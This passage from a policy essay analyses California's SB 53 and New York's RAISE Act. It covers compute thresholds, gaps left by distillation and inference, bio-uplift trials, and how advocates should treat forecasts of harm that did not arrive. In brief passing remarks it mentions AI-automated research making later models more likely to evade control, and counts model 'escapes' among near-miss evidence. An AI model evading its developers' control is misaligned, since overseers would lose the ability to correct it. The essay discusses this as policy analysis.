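A large frontier developer would still have to assess catastrophic risk from using its models internally. If it concluded that automated research makes a later model more likely to evade control, that risk would belong in its assessment. But it could also conclude that there was no foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties, and neither act would require it to tell the state how much of its research is automated.

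Earlier bills came closer to covering automated research. SB 1047 would have required developers to describe how their tests addressed the possibility that a model could be used to create another model in a way that might cause critical harm, and the first version of RAISE had a similar clause. Neither clause is in the signed laws, so a state that wanted to know about automated research would need new legislation, perhaps with a disclosure requirement like the one Trahan wants to add to her federal bill.

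## Why do these laws count training computation?

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act address catastrophic risk only in models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that has nothing to do with weapons or crime. The threshold is practical because developers can estimate the number before training begins, and models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. But it suits some of the harms that advocates cite much better than others, and it hardly suits fraud at all.

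### How to work out training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. Training compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the top speed of each chip, the utilisation (the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice) and the training time in seconds.

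Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week and take about 10,000 years to reach 10^26.

Chips run below full speed on average because they spend some time waiting for data and for one another. GPT-4 gives a rough idea of the loss. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, which comes to about 6.4 × 10^25 operations at full speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training took roughly 1 to 4 × 10^25 operations. The chips therefore averaged between 16% and 62% of full speed, and one third is a reasonable guess.

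The H100, a later Nvidia chip, is about three times as fast as the A100, so it performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. At one-third utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take 10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 1/3) = 3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 347 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

| Utilisation | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One third | About 347 days | About 35 days |
| Two thirds | About 174 days | About 17 days |
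| Full speed (not achievable) | About 116 days | About 12 days |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's fleet had the computing power of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. At one-third utilisation, the 2023 fleet would have needed 34 days to perform 10^26 operations, and the 2025 fleet about two days. OpenAI could not have used every chip for training, since it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments, but a run of that size would have taken a much smaller share of its computing capacity in 2025 than in 2023.

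### Where lawmakers drew the line

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations. It set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. The EU chose 10^25 for general models. SB 1047 combined the 10^26 threshold with a cost test (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*).

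| Measure | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notice to the European Commission, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force |
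| SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 and more than $100 million, or 3 × 10^25 and more than $10 million for fine-tuning a covered model | Safety duties, audits and limits on release | Vetoed |
| RAISE as first signed (2025) | 10^26 and more than $100 million, or distillation from such a model | Safety duties, audits and limits on release | Replaced in March 2026 |
| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | 10^26 | Public reports and incident reports, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | In force in California, and from January 2027 in New York |

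The European threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider whose model crosses it can try to show that the model poses none, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its number of business users. SB 53 and RAISE allow neither.

In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model that had officially reached 10^26, and of only a handful in the EU above 10^25. They described the American order as aimed at models beyond the frontier and the European law as also covering models at the frontier. But Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the tenfold gap between the two thresholds is only about 17 months of growth.

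The first model in Epoch AI's dataset to pass 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order a month earlier, before anyone released a model known to exceed its main threshold, though companies may already have reported plans for such models. On current trends, about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 by the start of 2027, when RAISE takes effect, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

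New York's amendments to RAISE removed the $100 million cost test and the clause on distillation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Removing the cost test made the law broader, because chips keep getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a developer could rent enough chips for a 10^26-operation training run for about $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about price, so a model could have met the compute test but not the cost test.

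### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds treat training computation as an indirect measure of risk. They rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as developers train it with more computation. Models that make fewer errors tend to have more abilities, and more capable models tend to be riskier because criminals can do more with them and more people depend on them. Heim and Koessler admit that each of these links is imperfect and call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

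They therefore recommend this crude measure only as a first filter. It should trigger inexpensive duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and the test results should determine which expensive safeguards apply. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full study of the ecological risk.

Training compute is a useful measure for these laws because a developer knows it early, before there is a model whose abilities can be tested. It is also hard to manipulate, since a developer who simply cuts the computation usually gets a worse model. And a company that rents out chips could confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model.

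*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes what should come after the filter. Tests would show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cyber ability. Companies and regulators would set capability thresholds by starting from a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can estimate AI risks that precisely, so Koessler and colleagues would base most decisions on capability thresholds for now.

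SB 53 follows part of this design. Its compute threshold determines which models are covered, and each large developer then sets its own capability thresholds in the framework it publishes. Legislators also wrote part of a risk threshold by specifying how severe a catastrophe must be, but they did not specify how likely it must be.

The filter argument justifies including some harmless models, but not missing dangerous ones. If a harmless model crosses the 10^26 threshold, its developer writes some unnecessary reports. But if a dangerous model stays below the threshold, no later step will catch it, because those steps apply only to models above it. The argument therefore depends on whether the dangerous models are above the threshold, and that varies with the harm.

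### Harms below the line

Compute thresholds are least suited to fraud and abuse imagery, because cheap tools are enough for both. Heim and Koessler do not think thresholds should be used for these harms. They argue that most AI rules, including criminal law and rules on discrimination, should apply whatever the size of the model.

A compute threshold suits some cybercrime risks better than others. A model far below the frontier can write a convincing phishing email. But Mythos Preview got further than earlier models in the British simulated attacks, so a compute threshold probably identifies the first models able to carry out a whole intrusion.

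Training computation is also a mixed indicator of biological risk, but for a different reason. A chatbot that helps an amateur work out why an experiment failed relies on broad knowledge and reasoning, which improve with scale. But scientists also use specialised tools, such as models that predict protein structure. Heim and Koessler report that these generally need about 100 times less computation than general-purpose models. A laboratory with only 100 H100s running at one-third utilisation would reach the order's biological threshold of 10^23 operations in about 35 days.

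SB 53 excludes such tools on two grounds: they fall far below 10^26 operations, and they are too specialised to count as foundation models. Heim and Koessler were unsure that a compute threshold makes sense for biology, because the quality of the data matters more there and a low threshold would cover many laboratories. But the exclusion means that SB 53 covers only one of the ways AI could contribute to engineered pandemics. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of companies' own safety frameworks in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that a focus on the misuse of advanced abilities sidelines the risks of current models, especially in combination with smaller specialised tools.

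The threshold therefore tracks general capability better than the harms. California's legislators came close to acknowledging this. In the findings at the start of the act, in AGORA's copy, they call for legislation that follows the frontier and gives warning of risks from "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies. They also concede that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

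A training compute threshold of 10^26 operations is convenient for an advocate who wants oversight of frontier developers but would rather not mention AGI, because it covers the companies that are trying to build it. But she will probably be asked why a law meant to prevent bioweapons doesn't cover biology tools. Her best answer is probably that nobody knows in advance what a model beyond the current frontier will be able to do, which is one of Heim and Koessler's reasons for including such models. She can believe this without believing that AGI is near. But this argument differs from a list of known harms, and legislators who have heard only the list could reasonably replace the compute threshold with something narrower.

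Critics might call the misuse justification a pretext. That charge is strong when a campaigner cites voice cloning to support a threshold of 10^26 operations, because voice cloning takes far less computation and the rule would not prevent it. The charge is weaker for help with pathogens and for autonomous hacking, because the most capable general models tend to gain these abilities first. A poor fit between the rule and the harm doesn't prove bad faith, since many laws written in good faith use crude proxies. Better evidence would be whether the campaigner also supports rules that fit the harm better, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA, or loses interest in rules that don't affect frontier developers.

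The critic can also cite *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study Newsom commissioned after his veto. It recommends choosing a threshold that matches the purpose of the rule. A legislature might exempt companies with few staff or little revenue to protect start-ups, or look at how models score on tests of dangerous abilities to discourage their misuse. The report advises against using training compute alone and says that, if legislators use it at all, it may work best as a first filter.

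In his veto message, Newsom asked whether regulation should be based on a system's cost and computation or on its actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The two decisions are more consistent than they look, because SB 53 left out the vetoed bill's audits and limits on release, and a crude measure is easier to defend when it triggers only light requirements.

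### How the number ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log g years. An ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, or in about 1.3 years if it improves sixfold. Grok-3 passed 10^26 operations in February 2025, so a developer could match it with 10^25 operations by about March 2027 at the slower rate, or June 2026 at the faster one. Both rates are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.

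Whether this calls for a lower threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. Someone worried about misuse should want it to fall as efficiency improves, because expert help with a pathogen is just as dangerous when it comes from a model trained with little computation. Someone worried about AGI cares mostly about the leading systems, and should want the threshold to rise with the frontier so that regulators do not spend their time on 200 ordinary models. Heim and Koessler list reasons to move it in each direction. Two advocates who agreed on 10^26 in 2025 could therefore disagree by 2030 about whether to raise or lower it.

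It is also hard to decide which operations to count. After the main training run, developers improve a model through fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from scores. Heim and Koessler advised counting only the main run because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, though improvements made after the main run could help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Developers have since devoted more computation to reinforcement learning, so that advice is now outdated. SB 53 and RAISE count both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As Cooley points out, later training could push a model over the threshold even if the main run stayed below it.

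Their wording still leaves a gap. Suppose a company downloads an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to meet the threshold, and this company has used only a fifth of that amount. A lawyer could argue that the model counts as a frontier model but has no frontier developer. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that only use or host other firms' models are clearly outside the law.

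Neither law counts inference, the computation a model uses to answer a question. A model that works longer on a problem often gives a better answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference than usual can make up for about 100 times less training computation. On some tasks, a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26. The user pays for the extra inference every time, which limits what a petty criminal can do with it. A state, or a developer running its own models on its own research, could afford it.

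Distillation is probably the largest gap. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume distillation reduces the computation needed by up to a factor of ten, so the small model might need only 10^25 operations. New York's original act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Neither the final act nor SB 53 has such a clause. Distillation produces a new model rather than modifying the old one, so the large model's computation apparently does not count towards the small model's total. If the small model then helped someone make a weapon, the incident would not meet the legal definition of a catastrophe, because it would not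 involve a frontier model.

Outsiders also struggle to check who is covered. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, and its speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which spans the 10^26 threshold. Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies alone decide whether a law applies to them, many may conclude that it does not, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York. The largest developers have almost certainly passed 10^26 with some model, so this uncertainty matters mostly for the companies just behind them.

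The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against relying on compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk, warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete, and pointed out that they ignore improvements that don't add to training compute. Heim and Koessler replied that her account lacks nuance about the purpose of thresholds, since existing laws use them mostly to trigger scrutiny, and that the link between compute and risk would probably weaken only gradually.

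Hooker's criticism is largely right about misuse, because inference and distillation let dangerous abilities appear in models below the threshold. It is weaker against using the threshold to identify the leading developers. Grok 4's training run, the largest Epoch AI lists, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, and the companies that train models on that scale are still the ones at the frontier.

### Other ways to decide who is covered

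Legislators already combine compute with revenue in the $500 million test for large frontier developers, which includes affiliates' revenue. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of generic company-size tests, because a small firm such as DeepSeek can build an influential model and a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Adding a compute test solves the problem of the huge firm, since a supermarket chain that has never trained a frontier model is exempt whatever its revenue.

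The revenue threshold makes the first problem worse. A start-up could raise $5 billion, train a model with 10^27 operations, and use it only to speed up its own research, selling nothing. Unless a parent company's revenue put it over the threshold, it would not need a safety framework and would not have to send the state summaries of risk from internal use. Anyone who worries about AGI should want to hear from this company more than almost any other.

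New York's original act defined a large developer by its spending on computation, more than $100 million in total and more than $5 million on a single frontier model. The amended act uses revenue instead, which narrowed the group of companies with extra duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

A legislature could also regulate companies instead of models, for example by placing duties on any firm that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research. Such a rule would apply however the firm divides its computation between training, reinforcement learning and inference, and the firm could not avoid it by distilling a small model. It would also cover models that the firm never releases. Bommasani and colleagues object to "customary" measures of company size, but this does not rule out a measure designed for the AI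 industry.

Spending thresholds would need updating too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have missed Anthropic in 2023 and would be far below its spending now. Much of that money pays for serving customers, so regulators would have to separate it from research spending, and companies would have a reason to blur the two. A spending threshold would also miss a small firm with a dangerous biology tool, just as the compute threshold does.

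Capability thresholds fit the misuse argument best, because they measure the abilities people worry about. An early version of SB 1047 moved toward them by also covering any model trained with enough computation that it could be expected to match a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This would have kept pace with efficiency gains, but the final bill dropped the clause. A developer cannot be sure how a model will perform until after training, which is too late for rules about securing the training run. Capability tests are also immature, and Bommasani and colleagues note that it is unclear which ones are trustworthy enough to use in law. Regulators would still need an easy way to choose which models to test, and would probably use compute for that.

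An advocate who privately worries about AGI has a further reason to prefer a compute threshold. A threshold based on weapons and hacking capabilities would exempt a model that did poorly on both, even if it was excellent at AI research and its developer was using it to design a successor. The compute threshold would still cover that model. The advocate would lose that coverage if legislators took the misuse argument seriously enough to base the threshold on those capabilities.

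## What happens when the predicted harms do not come?

An advocate who defends a compute threshold by pointing to bioweapons needs legislators to keep believing in the danger. By December 2026, more than three years after an AI executive gave the US Senate a warning about biology that included a timeframe, nobody had publicly documented an attack with an AI-assisted biological weapon. A legislator could reasonably ask whether the warning was wrong and whether rules based on it should stay.

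### The forecast of 2023

At a hearing in July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive sorted AI's risks by when he expected them and asked senators to concentrate on those two to three years away (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether models could supply the difficult steps in misusing biology, which a person cannot find on Google or in a textbook. The models of the time supplied some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei warned of "a substantial risk" that models would supply all of them within two to three years if suitable safeguards were not in place.

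He was forecasting what models would be able to do, not predicting an attack. He also said that safeguards could prevent the danger, but press coverage left this out. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported his fear that AI could be used to create dangerous viruses "in as little as two years". A senator who remembered that story might have concluded in July 2025 that the forecast had failed, but one who had read the testimony would have waited until July 2026 and then asked whether a model without safeguards could supply every step. Researchers still disagree about whether one could.

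The case for governing AI through near-term harms is vulnerable to failed predictions. Amodei told the senators that long-term risks were too abstract and distant to approach easily through policy, and that it might be best to start with more imminent risks that "serve as practice for them". But a warning of imminent harm implies a date, and it loses credibility if that date passes without the harm. A year without harm does little to discredit someone who warns about superintelligence without giving a date, though such a warning is also much harder to test.

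Developers partly met Amodei's condition. Bommasani and colleagues recount that in April 2025 OpenAI reported its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic added precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4. If nobody has since used these companies' models to make a weapon, the safeguards may have worked, or the models may never have been capable enough.

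### Testing for uplift

Researchers can learn more from uplift experiments, which test how much AI helps attackers, than from waiting for an attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early one, in which 12 teams of three played attackers in four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, which experts in biology and security scored for feasibility. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to the scores. But only four teams worked without one, and differences between the teams' skills probably affected the scores much more than the chatbots did. The researchers also stated that they had not measured how far the models, which dated from summer 2023, were from being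 dangerous.

OpenAI's own experiment with biology experts and students, reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. According to Walsh (2024), critics objected to a statistical correction that changed which results counted as significant. Walsh also points out that the experiment tested access to information, not whether participants could make anything.

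*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test so far, a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with models managed (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

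So few people finished that the trial could not settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect and even a lower chance of success.

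That interval also includes the ratio of 2.25 that experts and practised forecasters predicted before the results. They expected 27% of people with models to finish the core tasks, against 12% without, and greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed. In other signs of modest help, people with models were ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps and completed the cell-culture task about six days sooner. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

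*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the RAND research institute, suggests why the models helped so little. In the task it examined, many people in the model group failed before the manual work began, often because a model gave them bad advice. The task began with choosing the right DNA fragments from a set of 17, which takes no manual skill. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the model group had chosen correctly and that only 12 of them then succeeded at the bench, which made manual skill look like the obstacle. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, about double the 21% that the original coding implied.

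Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift. That is also a forecast, and nobody has published such a trial. SecureBio has a position in the debate too. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), its scientists argue that lack of laboratory experience is weak protection against misuse, because the simplest route needs only basic skills.

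Models help novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four task sets where a comparison was possible. An advocate who cites this result without the laboratory trial is likely to raise expectations of harm that are not met.

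In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons, according to a *New York Times* analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the newspaper that chatbots' effect on the overall risk had been relatively limited so far, but that models built for biological research could change this.

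### Fake news and election deepfakes

OpenAI had given a similar warning in February 2019, when Amodei worked there. It announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Many researchers mocked the caution as publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse. The kind of misuse it had feared came with later models. Within a few years far better generators were free to use, and by 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than 1,000 sites filled largely with AI-written articles.

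The election warnings of 2024 failed more clearly. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI, and about half the world's adults lived in countries that voted that year. There were real incidents, including a call to thousands of voters days before the New Hampshire primary in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. But Meta reported after the year's major elections that AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Meta had an interest in a low figure, and its fact-checkers could not count fakes that nobody noticed. Still, no deepfake is known to have decided a major election in 2024.

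The predicted harms probably did not come because propagandists already had cheaper methods that worked. Prevention is a less convincing explanation. American regulators declared cloned voices in automated calls illegal in February 2024, and technology companies promised to label or remove deceptive fakes, but neither measure could have stopped a determined government.

### The harms that did arrive

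Of the harms Amodei predicted, cyberattacks came closest to his schedule. He named cybersecurity as a risk alongside biology in 2023, and a little over two years later an attacker used a developer's models to automate most of an intrusion. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Fraud grew too. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024, but these totals cover all internet crime, and the FBI did not know how much of it involved AI. AI's role is clearer in single cases, such as that of an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, who transferred about $25 million in early 2024 after a video call with fakes of his colleagues.

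Families have also linked deaths to chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him. OpenAI denied responsibility, and more families have sued since. These lawsuits are allegations, and suicide rarely has a single cause, but hardly anyone had predicted when this harm would occur. Amodei's examples of short-term risks in 2023 were privacy, copyright, bias, accuracy and misinformation.

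Terrorists have used chatbots, though not for biological weapons. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models, including to design explosive devices.

Many concrete harms have occurred, but most of them do little to support the case for frontier rules. Fraud and chatbot deaths have the most victims but fall largely outside SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. Biological harms fit that definition best but are the least documented. Only hacking has both documented harms and a close tie to frontier models.

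### What three quiet years can show

A catastrophe that is unlikely in any one year will usually not happen over a few years, whether or not the warnings about it are right. Suppose one official puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe at 5% and another puts it at 0.5%. The chance of three years without one is about 0.86 (0.95³) if the first official is right and about 0.985 (0.995³) if the second is, so both should expect three quiet years.

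After three years without the predicted harms, someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should put 0.857 ÷ (0.857 + 0.985), or about 47%, on the 5% view. It would take 15 such years in total for that probability to fall to a third, and almost 48 for it to fall to 10%.

The absence of the predicted harms is much stronger evidence against a bolder claim than against a modest one. In the table, the observer again starts with equal belief in each claim and in the 0.5% view.

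| Yearly chance claimed | Chance of three quiet years if the claim is true | Belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | 47% |
| 20% | 0.51 | 34% |
| 50% | 0.125 | 11% |

An advocate who implies that an attack is more likely than not each year should lose most of her credibility after three years without one. When advocates give no number, readers can't work out how much credibility they should lose. In September 2026 Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that his group anticipated a "Mythos moment" for biology and "potentially" a real bioweapon incident on a societal scale "in the next year". A year without such an incident would be considerable evidence against that forecast if "potentially" means 50%, but almost none if it means 2%.

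The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which is doubtful for AI. If risk grows with the models' abilities, a year with only 2023's models is weak evidence about the risk in a year with 2026's.

People also use a lack of evidence to judge how much time is left. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argued that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at a technician's level, and inferred that there was "plenty of time" to make superintelligence safe. By the autumn of 2026, developers were claiming that their agents did a substantial part of such work. Those claims are self-reported, but even if Brookings was right about July 2025, nobody could tell from the state of AI at one moment how fast it would change.

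Near misses are better evidence of risk than years without an accident. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. Even if each launch had a 28% chance of failing, nine successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. NASA had better evidence in the damaged seals that engineers had found after earlier shuttle flights. For AI, the equivalents of a damaged seal are blocked attempts, escapes and test results, and a government sees them only if someone is required to report them.

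### How people react to a false alarm

When a predicted harm does not come, audiences often don't consider how likely it was. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a swine flu that scientists thought resembled the 1918 strain. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated that autumn. The pandemic never came. The vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse, in roughly one in 100,000 people who received it. The government stopped the programme in December, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job.

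Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, two Harvard scholars who reviewed the affair for the next health secretary, criticised officials for deciding too much too early, not for worrying. Officials could have ordered the vaccine in March and waited to see whether the virus spread before injecting anyone, but they made both decisions at once and set no point at which to reconsider. Much of the damage also came from the vaccine itself, whereas a requirement to test AI models and report the results would not paralyse anyone if the alarm proved false.

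The millennium bug is the opposite case, because the remedy may be why so little went wrong. Old programs stored years as two digits, so computers might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent, by common estimates, at least $300 billion on repairs, and very little broke on 1 January 2000. Critics pointed out that countries that had done much less, such as Italy and Russia, also escaped serious trouble. Defenders replied that those countries depended less on old software and had benefited from repairs that suppliers made elsewhere. Little would have broken whether the repairs were effective or unnecessary, so the outcome alone cannot settle the dispute.

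One way to tell whether precautions prevented a harm or the threat was overstated is to look where the precaution was missing. In Sheffield, a hospital computer with the Y2K bug miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. This showed that the fault was real, though not that it would have caused a disaster. Hong and colleagues similarly switched off the models' safety classifiers. Those filters therefore can't explain their result, which is some evidence about the models' ability, at least for the models of mid-2025.

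Researchers have studied repeated false alarms most closely with tornadoes, since about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are followed by no tornado. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where more of the recent warnings had been false. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, the actual rate of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents took shelter. False alarms may therefore lead people to ignore later warnings, but they don't reliably do so, even for a familiar hazard. With AI, the audience that matters is a few dozen legislators and their staff. They remember who warned them of what, and opponents will remind them of the predictions that failed.

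So far, official support for work on biological risks has not faded, even though the predicted harms have not occurred. In the autumn of 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports. But alarm over AI's hacking ability had grown all year, and The Irish Times says it intensified concern about biology. Harm from hacking had already occurred, and it was probably sustaining belief in the biological risk.

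### Should governments wait for evidence?

People who doubt the forecasts often ask for evidence-based policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California's approach must be based on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill said there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The investor Martin Casado argued that new rules should wait until people understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt any "highly committal" policy.

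This position is reasonable because rules cost money, some do harm, and a government that acted on every forecast would also act on the bad ones.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased towards showing little harm, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and the industry funds or employs many of the researchers who study it. Tobacco and oil companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research. Casper and colleagues add that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not make the article's argument wrong.

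Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence. The 15 they list include registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

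The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and colleagues, writing for California in 2025, count modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, and note that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great harm. They also recommend policies that generate evidence. However, the nuclear comparison makes AI forecasts look more reliable than they are. Physicists could calculate a bomb's yield from a well-tested theory, but biologists have no theory that predicts how many novices will finish a laboratory task, as the forecasts for the 2025 trial showed.

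Casper and colleagues also dismiss the burden of registration too quickly, calling it "practically negligible" beside the long list of AI's possible harms. They should compare it with the harm that registration would prevent, which could be small if nobody at the agency reads the forms. But their main argument still holds, and it helps advocates whose forecasts haven't come true. Banning a model's release requires a fairly confident belief that the model is dangerous, and each year without the predicted harm weakens the case for a ban. A duty to report incidents requires only the belief that nobody knows how dangerous the models are. SB 53 consists mostly of duties like this, so a failed forecast weakens the case for it less than it would have weakened the case for SB 1047.

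### Warnings that can survive a quiet year

If an advocate warns that AI will help terrorists start a pandemic within two years and none comes, people will stop listening. A warning lasts longer if it describes what researchers have measured. For example, an advocate could tell a committee in December 2026 that the only large laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025 and found no significant gain for novices, that newer models avoid some of the errors that held those novices back, and that nobody has yet repeated the trial. These statements will still be true if no attack happens next year, and the committee could act on them by paying for another trial.

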